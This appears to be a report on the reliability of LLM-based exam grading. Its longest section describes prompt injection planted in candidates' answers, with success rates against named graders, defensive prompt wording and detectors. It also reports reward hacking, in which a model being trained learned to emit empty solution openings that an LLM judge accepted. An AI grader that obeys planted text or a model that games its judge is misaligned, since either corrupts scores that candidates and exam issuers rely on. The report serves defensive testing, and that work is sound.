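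Orfanos and Kopoin (2026), in *Leveraging AI for Competency Assessments*, report an extreme case from actuarial education. They had six AI graders, two each built on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, rate 144 practice exercises on five criteria. One ChatGPT grader, which had instructions to keep its scores to a certain spread, kept returning the same few totals, such as 23, 19 and 13, and gave nearly uniform marks across the criteria. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.008 with the other graders' scores. Yet the spread of its scores and its apparent ability to separate strong work from weak both looked satisfactory, so those statistics alone would not have revealed the problem. AI models had written the exercises and no human scored them, so the study is better evidence of how a grader can go wrong than of how often graders do so with students' work.

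### How much of a score comes from the grader

Generalizability theory estimates how much each of these sources of error contributes to the variation in scores. The analysis requires several graders to score the same answers, preferably more than once. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian data, differences between essays on the same question accounted for 57% of the variation and differences in severity between graders for 17%. Another 14% came from graders scoring particular essays higher or lower than the essay's average score and the grader's overall severity would predict, and 8% came from a grader giving the same essay different scores on different runs. The essay questions accounted for the rest.

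The share of the variation that the theory attributes to the essays depends on how the issuer will use the score. If one grader ranks all the candidates, its severity affects everyone equally and doesn't change the ranking, so the share is 57 ÷ (57 + 14 + 8), or about 0.72. If candidates must clear a fixed pass mark, severity counts as error and the share falls to 57 ÷ (57 + 14 + 8 + 17), or about 0.59. Averaging ten runs of the same model reduces only the 8, which raises the share from 0.59 to 0.64. Measuring the grader's severity and subtracting it helps more than running the grader again.

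*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies generalizability theory to scores from two human and seven AI graders on an American exam in Chinese. The humans were more reliable overall, and combining human and AI scores improved reliability. But if every grader makes the same mistake about an essay, the analysis counts that mistake as a real difference between essays.

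### Panels of several AI graders

An issuer might hope that several models would correct one another, as a second examiner corrects the first. That works only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel of k graders is worth when their errors have an average correlation r:

independent votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

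Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human opinions on each item as the reference. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted for about 2.2 independent votes, and a panel of any size with that correlation would count for at most 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. On one of the three datasets, the best single model was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) calculated in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten judges counted for about 3.5 independent ones.

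The results for essays are similar. At each of the three universities, Corsi and colleagues' best panel was no more accurate than the best single model, because all three models overrated weak work and underrated strong work. Orfanos and Kopoin got a reliability of 0.58 from all six of their graders and 0.74 from the best four, which left out both ChatGPT graders. They picked those four after trying all 63 combinations on the same exercises, so the reliability on new exercises would probably be lower than 0.74.

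A panel of models can also hide a gap in the rubric. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave 15 answers to a mock Thai bar exam to three qualified examiners and 26 models. Where the official rules were clear, the examiners and models agreed closely. The rules did not cover answers that reached the correct conclusion but omitted the decisive section of the statute. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2. Most of the models agreed with the first two, and none consistently gave the third examiner's scores. The study is small, but the same case arises in the complaints exam when a letter reaches the right decision without naming the clause. If human graders split over that letter, the issuer would go back to the rubric, whereas a unanimous panel of models might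 leave the gap unnoticed.

### Candidates who write in a second language

A grader can also have an acceptable overall kappa and still treat one group differently. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested a version of Google's open model Gemma 3, fine-tuned (trained further) on 480 essays. The test set was 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, ETS's test of English for non-native speakers, with 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 first languages. ETS's graders had sorted the essays into low, medium and high bands. The model's kappa was 0.702, just above the usual threshold.

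Yet within every band, the model scored native speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish above native speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On a five-point scale, the gap was 0.21 points in the low band, 0.33 in the medium and 0.30 in the high. Of the essays that ETS had rated low, the model moved about half of the European writers' essays up a band, but only a third of the East Asian writers'. The mix of languages in the training essays doesn't explain the gap, since Korean and Spanish speakers supplied similar numbers of essays and the model erred in opposite directions for them.

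Gayed offers two explanations. The bands are wide, so European writers may have been nearer the top of each one. Or the model may react to habits of phrasing and organization that the TOEFL rubric doesn't penalize. Public data include only each essay's band, so they can't distinguish between the two.

A smaller experiment gives some support to the idea that AI graders react to phrasing. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 short essays and reworded them with non-native phrasing while keeping the content the same. They told two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, to ignore writing style. Llama still scored the reworded essays 1.35 points lower out of 10, and Qwen scored them 0.90 lower. Rewording made almost no difference on programming answers. The samples are small and the researchers invented the non-native phrasing, but in Messick's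 terms a penalty like this is a flaw in the test.

The direction of the bias depends on the grader. FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* describes an ETS analysis of 13,121 school essays in which GPT-4o scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than human graders did, compared with 0.9 points lower for white, Black and Hispanic students. According to the same article, e-rater used to overrate TOEFL essays from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, perhaps because some candidates had memorized well-built paragraphs that human readers recognized as off topic. An issuer therefore has to compare human and model scores separately for each large group of candidates, and repeat the comparison when the model changes.

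### Why good agreement on honest answers is not enough

In honest essays, the qualities a rubric rewards are correlated with others it doesn't mention, such as length, so kappa doesn't show which of them a grader is using. Rangel and Davalos built the length-only grader that Attali and Burstein had described. They used 100 human-scored essays to work out how to convert word count into a score, and on the remaining essays the grader reached a kappa of 0.688, higher than any of the 18 downloadable models.

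They then combined length with the average score m of the three best of those models, and kappa rose to 0.758, slightly above the agreement between humans. One version of their formula was:

score before rounding = −6.91 + 0.57 × m + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

Doubling the number of words adds 1.39 × ln 2, or about 0.96, to the score, nearly a whole level on the six-point scale. If the extra words are padding and don't change the three models' outputs, the candidate gains that much without improving the answer. The step that brought the grader up to human standard on honest answers therefore also made it easier to game.

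Finding such a weakness requires answers in which features that usually occur together, such as length, correct spelling and relevance, vary separately. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes one way to make them: alter real answers by repeating their text to add length, adding spelling errors or substituting an answer to a different question, then compare the scores of the altered and original versions. An ordinary sample of honest answers contains few such cases and no planted instructions, so a grader that follows planted instructions can have the same kappa on that sample as one that ignores them.

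## Checking that instructions planted in an answer cannot raise the score

Planted instructions can work because an LLM grader reads the candidate's answer and the issuer's instructions as one text. The issuer can put labels around the answer, but the labels are part of that text too. Developers train these models to follow instructions, and according to *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026), a model treats all instructions equally unless it was trained to rank some above others.

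In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) measured attention in one small grader, Qwen3-4B. Attention is the weight that a model gives to each part of its input as it writes its output. When the researchers planted text in an answer, the grader gave that text more attention than it gave the rubric.

Some planted text addresses the grader directly and claims authority over the marking. Other planted text contains no command and imitates material that often appears in graders' prompts, such as marked sample answers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that researchers have already hidden instructions in public manuscripts to sway AI reviewers.

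### How far planted text raises scores

Li and colleagues at Michigan State University tested planted instructions on 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions on artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science. They assumed the cheat did not know the questions, the rubric or which model was grading, so the same planted text had to serve for every question. Five models graded the answers with and without it, five times each. On average, 56.9% of the altered answers scored higher than the originals.

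That figure counts any rise as a success, however small. Because scores vary from run to run, some altered answers would have scored higher by luck. On the essays, 9% of the answers containing direct commands counted as successes against Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the average score rose by only 0.4% of the scale, indistinguishable from no change. In a test with a defence in place, 20% of one group of altered answers counted as successes against Llama 3.1, even though the average score fell by almost 5%.

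The average gain is the better guide to what a cheat could expect. The table shows results for direct commands, averaged over the study's four question sets, with gains as a percentage of the maximum score.

| Grader | Altered answers that scored higher | Average gain, no defence | Average gain, grader told to ignore planted text | Average gain, separate detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 77% | 23 | 11 | 3 |
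| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 43 | 32 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 61 | 55 | 2 |

Text imitating marked samples raised Claude's scores by about 14% of the scale on average. In the complaints exam, that would lift a letter worth 56 to the pass mark of 70. An issuer that tested only direct commands would probably choose Claude, because it looks safe against them.

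In a smaller experiment, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) planted one sentence in each of 100 ninth-grade essays from a trial run of Estonia's school-leaving exam (*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*). With no protection, GPT-4.1 gave the altered essays 6.43 more points on average on a 27-point scale. Gains ranged from 2 to 16 points, so chance does not explain the result. GPT-4.1's scores on the full set of ninth-grade essays averaged nearly 18, so the planted sentence gained roughly two thirds of the remaining nine or so points.

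The Estonian grader marked each of the nine criteria in a separate request. This reduces halo effects but gave no protection against the planted sentence, because every request included it along with the essay. Karjus and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old, and describe the experiment as a small investigation.

Evidence on newer models is thinner, and much of it comes from AI systems that review research papers. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several of these systems on 50 rejected papers with planted text. The system with the smallest average change had a standard deviation of 1.85 points in its scores, so a few papers' scores must have changed a lot even though the average hardly changed. Another system's scores barely changed, probably because it gave almost every paper between 4 and 6. A grader that bunches its scores this way can look hard to manipulate.

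A grader that resists planted commands may still be swayed by other kinds of persuasion. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) attached plausible explanations to answers and found that every model it tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna became more likely to accept the answers.

### Telling the grader to treat the answer as data

The easiest defence is to add a few sentences to the prompt, telling the grader that everything between two markers is the candidate's work and that it must not follow instructions found there. Li and colleagues tried several versions of this. Scores of honest answers changed by less than 1%, and Qwen3-4B's average gain from direct commands fell from 21% of the scale to 4%.

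The defence did much less elsewhere. With it in place, the share of altered answers that scored higher stayed above 30% for most of the models. When the planted text imitated marked samples, Qwen3-4B's average gain fell only from 43% to 40%. This is unsurprising, since the defence is just another instruction in the model's input, and the model can still follow the planted text instead. The position of the warning may also matter. On Qwen3-4B, a warning placed before the answer reduced attention to the planted text by 54.5%, while warnings placed after the answer reduced it by about 30%. But attention is only a rough guide to scores, and this comparison covers one small model.

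The small effect on honest candidates depends on the wording of the grader's instructions. Habibullah and colleagues gave LLM graders a computer-vision exam that 570 students had taken, marked out of 35, on which two human graders differed by 2.61 points on average. They then added three sentences telling the grader to be harsh, award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit for code that did not run. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 points to 4.43. Of 17 open models, 14 were off by at least 8 points on average, and three of those gave nearly everyone zero. On a second exam, the same sentences made seven of the 17 models more accurate, because those models had been marking too generously.

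Issuers may be tempted to write something similar to those sentences as a defence against planted text, though that was not their original purpose. In one instruction, Li and colleagues told the grader to give the lowest score to answers that were empty or purely manipulative. An issuer that adds such a line has to repeat its checks on honest answers, even if the line looks harmless.

### Screening answers with a separate detector

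A detector is a second model that reads each answer before grading and flags suspected planted text. The best one in the Michigan State study, PIGuard, caught 94% of direct commands, 88% of commands that another model had written and refined, and 78% of the imitated samples. OSS-Guard caught 96% of the direct commands but only 7% of the refined commands and 3% of the imitated samples. Detectors mostly recognize the kinds of attacks in their training data, so a high score on familiar attacks is weak evidence that a detector will catch new ones.

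The detector column in the table also makes the method look better than it is, because Li and colleagues assumed that every flagged answer would go back to the score it had before alteration. In a real exam nobody has the unaltered answer, so someone must remove the planted text and grade the rest, or decide that the candidate has forfeited the mark.

Long answers can be harder to screen. PIGuard caught all the direct commands in the chemistry and earth-science answers but only about 75% of those in essays. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) notes that research papers are far longer than the 512 tokens (word fragments) that standard BERT models, a family of small language models, can read at once. It is unclear whether length explains the weaker result on essays, but an issuer should find out how much of each letter its detector reads.

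Honest candidates risk being falsely accused. Going by the study's figures, PIGuard wrongly flagged three or four honest answers in every 1,000. Suppose 10,000 people take the complaints exam and 20 of them plant direct commands. The detector would catch about 19 cheats and flag between 30 and 40 honest letters, so most of those flagged would be innocent. A general-purpose open model flagged about 22% of honest answers on artificial intelligence and 29% of honest essays, which would make it useless here. Complaint letters carry an added risk of false flags, since a good one may tell the customer to disregard an earlier decision.

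A flag should therefore send the letter to a person and never fail the candidate automatically. The exam rules should still forbid planted text. Most research conferences forbid it and reject a paper if they find any, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). Collecting answers as plain text also helps, because candidates then can't use formatting to hide words from a human reader.

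### Answers that pass with nothing in them

Some graders give credit to answers that contain neither an instruction nor any content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this by accident while training a model with an LLM judge's verdicts as the reward. The model stopped solving problems and began to produce short phrases that would normally introduce a solution, and the judge kept accepting them.

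They then tested ten such answers, including punctuation marks and stock openings, on five sets of questions. Each judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the response matched it. Averaged over all the questions, GPT-o1 passed 6.0% of these empty answers, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%, GPT-4o 14.6% and Llama 3 70B 80.6%. Some individual rates were much higher than these averages. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, accepted one of the ten answers on 57.7% of the questions in a school mathematics set.

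Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered the false-pass rate of a large Qwen model from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised a small one's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge only compared the response with the correct answer, cut the large model's rate on simple arithmetic problems from 87.6% to zero. This fix is of little use for the complaints exam, where a grader can't judge a letter without the claim file. Retraining worked best. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of opening sentences labelled as wrong to 160,000 ordinary examples, and the retrained judges passed fewer than 1% of the empty answers while agreeing with humans about as well as before.

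These were yes-or-no verdicts by models that are now more than a year old, and a grader that marks letters out of 100 may behave differently. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* reports a more reassuring result for a system built on GPT-5-generation models, which scored short answers about handling situations at work or in study. Repeating an answer's text lowered its score slightly. When the researchers paired 545 answers with the wrong questions, the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69 on a scale from 1 to 5, but only 13.2% of the mismatched answers got the minimum. A pass rule like Pearson's, which gives no marks for style when the content mark is zero, protects against irrelevant answers only if the grader actually gives them a zero.

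### A test to run before launch and after every change

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade law exams, recommends giving the grader answers whose correct result is known in advance. For the complaints exam, a set of such answers could look like this.

| Test answer | Required result |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only punctuation | Zero |
| The claim file copied out | Zero or close to it |
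| A good letter about a different claim | Fail on content |
| A letter that meets the listed criteria but contains a serious error | Fail |
| The issuer's own model letter | Clear pass |
| A failing letter with planted text added | No higher than without it |
| An honest letter telling the customer to disregard an earlier one | Normal score, no accusation |

The letter with a serious error tests the rubric as much as the model. Nagl describes a Polish exam on which an LLM grader, using the official criteria, scored three judgments at 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examining committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a model to search for such answers, which meet every criterion but fail the task, so that the issuer can fix the criteria before a candidate finds the gap.

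Testing for planted text requires a larger sample. The issuer could take 300 letters that human graders marked between 40 and 60, scores that will seldom rise to 70 by chance, and grade each letter twice unaltered and once with each kind of planted text. The two unaltered runs show how often scores rise by chance, a baseline that the 56.9% figure lacks. For each kind of planted text, the issuer should record the average gain, the largest single gain and the number of letters that cross the pass mark. If none of the 300 crosses, the true rate for that kind of text is probably below 1%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials.

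Whoever writes the planted text should have read the grader's prompt, since a determined cheat might have. The issuer should also withhold some examples from the people who tune the defences, or the test will only measure how well the defences handle examples they were tuned on. The examples must run through the complete system, including the detector, alongside several hundred honest letters to count the false accusations.

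A pass shows only that the known attacks fail, as Nagl points out. From 2 December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require providers of exam-grading systems to make them robust against manipulation, and a dated record of such tests would still be useful evidence.

In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) describe an exam they built at the University of Illinois, in which a model interviews students by text chat. They tried it on 11 simulated candidates. Six of these cheated, one by planting instructions, and all six got the lowest grade. The topic was a scientific procedure they had invented, because a model playing a student who doesn't know a real subject tends to reveal what it knows. An issuer of the complaints certificate could write a fictional insurance policy for the same purpose.

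Challen and Zilles reran the 11 conversations, with 619 automatic checks, before putting changes into use. One revision was meant only to change when the interview ended, but the rerun showed that it also shifted the grades of the weaker simulated students, and they corrected it before it affected any real student. The test still missed that the system credited students for points its own questions had prompted. This was the main reason the system gave its top grade to 20 of 40 real attempts, while a different model that reread the transcripts after the course gave it to two. Challen and Zilles then added a simulated student who knows everything but volunteers nothing, and the old system gave that student the top grade too. An issuer can extend its own test in the same way, by adding a version of any planted text found in a real exam.

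## Checking whether the grader favours polished, machine-written prose

An answer can earn marks it doesn't deserve even if it contains no planted instruction for the grader. A candidate may hand in prose that a language model wrote or polished, or reproduce such prose from memory, and the grader may reward the polish as if it were skill. The candidate may not mean to game the exam, but if the grader overrates machine-written prose, candidates who write without help are at a disadvantage.

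### E-rater and 2,000 machine-written essays

The clearest evidence comes from ETS, which tested its own scoring program, e-rater. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten models, three from 2024 and seven from 2023, each write 100 essays of about 500 words on each of two real GRE questions. The GRE's professional graders scored all 2,000 essays from 0 to 6 without knowing that any came from a machine, and e-rater scored them too. The table gives the average scores for six of the models.

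| Writer | Human graders | e-rater | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | 0.67 |
| Llama (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

For the other four models, the gap was between 0.58 and 0.69. E-rater put the models in roughly the right order, but it missed most of the differences between essays. It gave every GPT-4o essay a 5 or a 6, while the human graders gave 39% of them a 4 or lower. The 2023 Llama got the lowest human scores, and e-rater overrated it the most. If a graduate school required a 4, then 1.5% of that model's essays would qualify on the human scores and 78.5% on e-rater's.

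The feature values show how this happens. Zhong and colleagues compared the machine-written essays with 200 that real candidates had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. GPT-4o's essays had about half the human level of spelling and punctuation errors, and they used longer words. Converted back from logarithms, they typically had about 12 parts of 44 words each, while the human essays had about eight parts of 73 words. The human writers developed each part at greater length but did worse on most of the other features. Even the 2023 Llama, whose essays the graders mostly found seriously flawed or worse, made fewer usage and punctuation errors than the real candidates.

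A grader fitted to human essays can score clean machine-written prose too high. Suppose essays with almost no language errors average 5.5 among human writers, because the few people who can write that cleanly in 30 minutes also tend to argue well. A formula fitted to those essays will give clean prose about 5.5. A language model writes cleanly however weak its argument is, so its essay gets about 5.5 even if it deserves 4.5. Measuring how well the grader agrees with human raters on honest answers would not reveal this error.

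Hao, who also worked on the study, does not conclude that e-rater is flawed, but he wants scoring systems to change. The checks that run before scoring already look for memorized and off-topic essays, and he wants them to look for machine-written ones too where the rules forbid them. He also wants scores to depend less on surface features and more on evidence, reasoning and depth of analysis. He thinks the problem mostly affects unsupervised writing, since a supervised test can keep chatbots out. But a candidate can still memorize a machine-written paragraph before a supervised test.

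Hao's second change is harder than it sounds. E-rater uses features such as grammar and word choice partly because software can compute them easily, and nobody has a measure of reasoning that is as easy to compute. An LLM grader is the obvious substitute, so the next question is whether it has the same weakness.

### Rubrics that pay for polish

Replacing the software with human graders does not solve the problem if the rubric rewards what machines do well. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, re-analysed the scores that three Korean undergraduates in Korean language and literature gave to 30 school-level essays, 24 written by four models and six by students. On a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria, the machine essays averaged 71.79 and the student essays 53.44. Spelling and a suitably formal register accounted for 8.19 points of that gap, or 45%. All three raters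 gave every machine essay full marks for spelling.

The student essays did best, or tied for best, on creativity and natural Korean phrasing, but the three readers agreed least on those criteria. An issuer that moves weight from spelling to creativity would therefore remove an advantage for machine prose but make its grades somewhat less reliable. The size of the gap shouldn't be taken too seriously, because there were only six student essays, the readers had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch were machine-written, and they guessed the source of each essay while scoring it.

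Karjus and colleagues draw a similar lesson from Estonian school-leaving essays. They argue that high marks for machine-written essays show the extent to which current rubrics describe properties a model can reliably produce, and should not be treated as a comparison of machines with students.

Polishing also removes differences between candidates. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 mini was asked to improve 1,375 school essays using three prompts. The variation between essays in how their parts connect fell by 70% to 78%. If candidates can use such a tool, a criterion like "well organized" hardly separates them, much as the style mark stopped separating candidates in the complaints exam once everyone had 100.

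### What an LLM grader might be rewarding

LLM graders seem to favour machine-written prose. Inoshita and colleagues cite work by Bevilacqua and others, which found that LLM essay graders rate GPT-written text above human text. LLM graders also penalise prose that looks unpolished. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that models mark spelling and grammar strictly, perhaps because they are given no information about the writers and so apply the standard of an ideal native speaker. In the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, essays reworded in informal language or with non-native phrasing scored below their human marks.

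A high score for machine-written text has three possible explanations, and an issuer would respond to each differently. The text may be better, in which case the score is right and the issue is whether the candidate wrote it. The grader may favour model-written prose in general, as other models do, in which case buying a grader from another company won't help. Or the grader may show self-preference, scoring text from its own model above equally good text from elsewhere, which gives an advantage to candidates who happen to use the same chatbot as the issuer.

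### Cover letters and résumés

Most of the large experiments come from hiring, where applicants write with language models and employers screen with them. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, November 2026) is an audit covering ten job adverts and 50 real CVs for each. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, 5,500 in total. Nine of the models then scored every candidate from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone, and both together. The candidate is the same across the eleven letters, so differences between the scores come from the model that wrote each letter.

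When the evaluators saw only the letters, they scored those by Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 points above their own average and those by Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, 0.53 points below it. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage for any writer shrank to 0.12. They agreed much less about which writers were best, with the average rank correlation falling from 0.63 to 0.27, but agreed as closely as before about which candidates were strong. Self-preference became the more visible effect. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 above its average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own.

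Pagan and colleagues also estimated how this could affect a shortlist. They ranked each job's 50 candidates by CV, gave the top 25 letters from one model and the bottom 25 letters from another, and counted how many of the top 25 lost their places. Ordinary variation in the scores displaced about two even when everyone used the same model. The worst pairing, with Llama 3.1 8B for the strong candidates and DeepSeek V3.2 for the weaker ones, displaced another 1.8, roughly doubling the error. Real applicants would not divide so neatly between models, but anyone who lost a place this way would never find out.

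The audit contains no letters written by people. An earlier experiment compares human and machine text, but only for the short summary at the top of a résumé. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés from before chatbots were common and had several models write a new summary from the rest of each one. They then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the original.

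The larger models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%, measured as the probability of choosing their own summary minus the probability of choosing the human one, after adjustment for length, tone and other measurable features. GPT-4o, at 82%, chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Models also chose their own summaries in cases where human annotators had judged the original better. In a simulated contest of five human and five machine summaries for four interview places, applicants who used the evaluator's model were 23% to 60% more likely to get through, depending on the occupation.

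When both summaries came from models, the pattern was no longer consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o also favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own. Measured against human annotators' judgements, none of the three models tested showed a statistically significant self-preference. This also casts doubt on the larger figures, because a model that picks its own text over a person's may prefer its own writing or any model's writing, and a two-way choice can't show which.

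### Shared taste or self-preference

An experiment in which several models judge one another's writing can separate the two. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five models each describe 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, then had the same models choose between each machine description and a human description of the same item. Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed their data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges.

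Żatuchin then looked for something extra where a model judged its own text. The results for each kind of item form a grid of five writers by five choosers, and he treats the share of choices that went to the machine text as a sum:

share = overall average + writer's effect + chooser's effect + own-model premium (only where writer and chooser are the same model)

With a complete grid, the premium is the average of the five own-model cells minus the average of the other twenty. It was 0.013 on products (0.788 − 0.775), −0.010 on papers and 0.054 on films. Over all three it was 0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046, so the data are consistent with no premium. A premium below roughly 0.03 could have gone undetected, but the shared taste is more than ten times that size. Żatuchin owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he discloses that the answer matters to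 his business. The data are public, though, and his rebuilt grids match the published ones.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found the opposite in medicine. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places for a small Qwen model and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the rubric, the average was almost the same, at 1.26 on a sample of 100 questions. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large.

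Both studies compare a model's judgement of its own text with other models' judgements of the same text, so neither counts good writing as self-preference. The arithmetic therefore does not explain their disagreement. Their materials differ more. In the product experiment, every description covers the same item from the same facts, and the competing text is always written by a human. In the medical study, each model decided for itself what the doctor should do and competed with other models. A model that favours one drug will write an answer recommending it and then judge that answer sound. The medical study also used models from 2026, while the product experiment used models from 2023 and 2024.

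Żatuchin gives some support to the idea that shared beliefs matter. He found a premium of 0.148 in an older experiment in which models read passages they had written themselves to answer a question. He notes that in that experiment a model's own text also repeats what the model already believes. This would be a serious problem for the complaints exam, because if the grader misreads an exclusion clause, a letter written by the same model may contain the same mistake and still get full content marks.

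### Wording, style and labels

Researchers have offered several other explanations for self-preference, including familiar wording. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and judges tend to score less surprising text higher whoever wrote it. This would also produce a shared taste among judges, since Zhong and colleagues found that human GRE essays were far more surprising to a standard model than machine essays were. But familiar wording does not seem to explain all self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared texts with similarly low perplexity. On a scale where 1 means no self-preference, it found a ratio of 1.03 on health questions but 1.48 on programming tasks.

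Pagan and colleagues suggest style as the explanation. They measured 20 properties of each letter, including length, readability, emotional tone and closeness in meaning to the job advert. Closeness to the advert had the strongest effect on scores. Together, the properties explained almost exactly as much of the variation in scores as knowing which model had written the letter. This is encouraging for exam issuers because the cause may be something they can measure. In an exam, the equivalent of closeness to the advert would be closeness to the question or the rubric. An issuer can test its effect by comparing the scores of two answers that meet the same criteria, one in the rubric's vocabulary and one in different words.

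Labels are a separate cause of bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the effect of each model's own wording by having ten models each choose 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own choices higher average scores, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. This counts against the idea that a model always favours what it would have chosen, though taste in stories may not work like belief about a drug.

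Next, the researchers told the judges that a selection was "your own" or came from "another language model". The label alone moved scores by 0.43 points, whether or not it was true. In the medical study, by contrast, showing the models' real names slightly weakened self-preference. Perhaps a model does not reliably connect a product name with itself. If a credential in working with AI asks candidates which tool they used, it should keep that information out of the grader's prompt.

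### How far the results carry over to exams

Very few of these results come from skill exams, and the exceptions don't test self-preference in an LLM grader.

| Study | What the graders judged | Human comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | GRE essays | Trained graders, blind | e-rater 0.30 to 2.22 points too high |
| Pagan and colleagues | Cover letters | None | Writer's model worth up to 0.45 points in 10, or 0.12 with the CV |
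| Xu and colleagues | Résumé summaries | 18 annotators, for some pairs | Own text beats human text, mixed results between models |
| Żatuchin | Descriptions of products, papers and films | Human judges, for two of the five writers | Shared taste, no detectable own-model premium |
| Ansari and colleagues | Answers to doctors' questions | Doctors' review unfinished | Own answers 1.22 places higher out of 8 |
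| Chae and colleagues | Sets of story ideas | None | No blind self-preference, but labels move scores |

The closest evidence from education is about feedback on students' work. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports that, compared with human experts, models gave higher scores to their own feedback and lower scores to feedback from teaching assistants.

When options compete, as in hiring and product choice, a tiny preference can decide between two similar descriptions, but an exam compares each answer with a fixed pass mark, so a small lift matters only to candidates just below it. The judges in the medical study also gave marks from 0 to 5, which allows a rough conversion of their preference into marks. Some judges are harsher than others. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges gave them, yet ranked them above 94% of their rivals. Averaging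 over all eight judges cancels the differences in severity and shows that judges lift their own model's answers by about 0.17 points, or a little over 3 marks in 100. In the complaints exam, that would raise a letter from 67 to the pass mark of 70, but a letter at 60 would still fail.

The purpose of the text also matters. Cover letters and product descriptions are meant to persuade, so much of what a grader can judge is their presentation. In the hiring audit, adding the CV cut the largest advantage by almost three quarters. Grading an exam question with a checkable answer is probably more like grading the letter with the CV, and grading an open essay more like grading the letter alone. This is a guess, but it fits Jadhav and colleagues' finding that rewording hardly changed scores for programming answers.

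Some effects, such as that of length, clearly do not carry over from one setting to another. In the medical study, doubling the length of an answer went with a gain of 1.31 places. In the essay studies described earlier, typical models marked the longest essays too low. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* found that extra text raised exam scores only when it added meaningful new information. An issuer therefore has to measure its grader's bias on its own exam rather than rely on a figure from a hiring paper.

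### A crossed audit

The issuer can measure this preference with a crossed audit, in which several models rewrite the same answers, several graders score every version, and people score them blind. For the complaints exam, the issuer would start with perhaps 40 honest letters from earlier candidates. Some should reach the wrong decision, or the right one for the wrong reason, because e-rater's largest error was on the weakest essays and a false pass happens when a bad letter's score is inflated.

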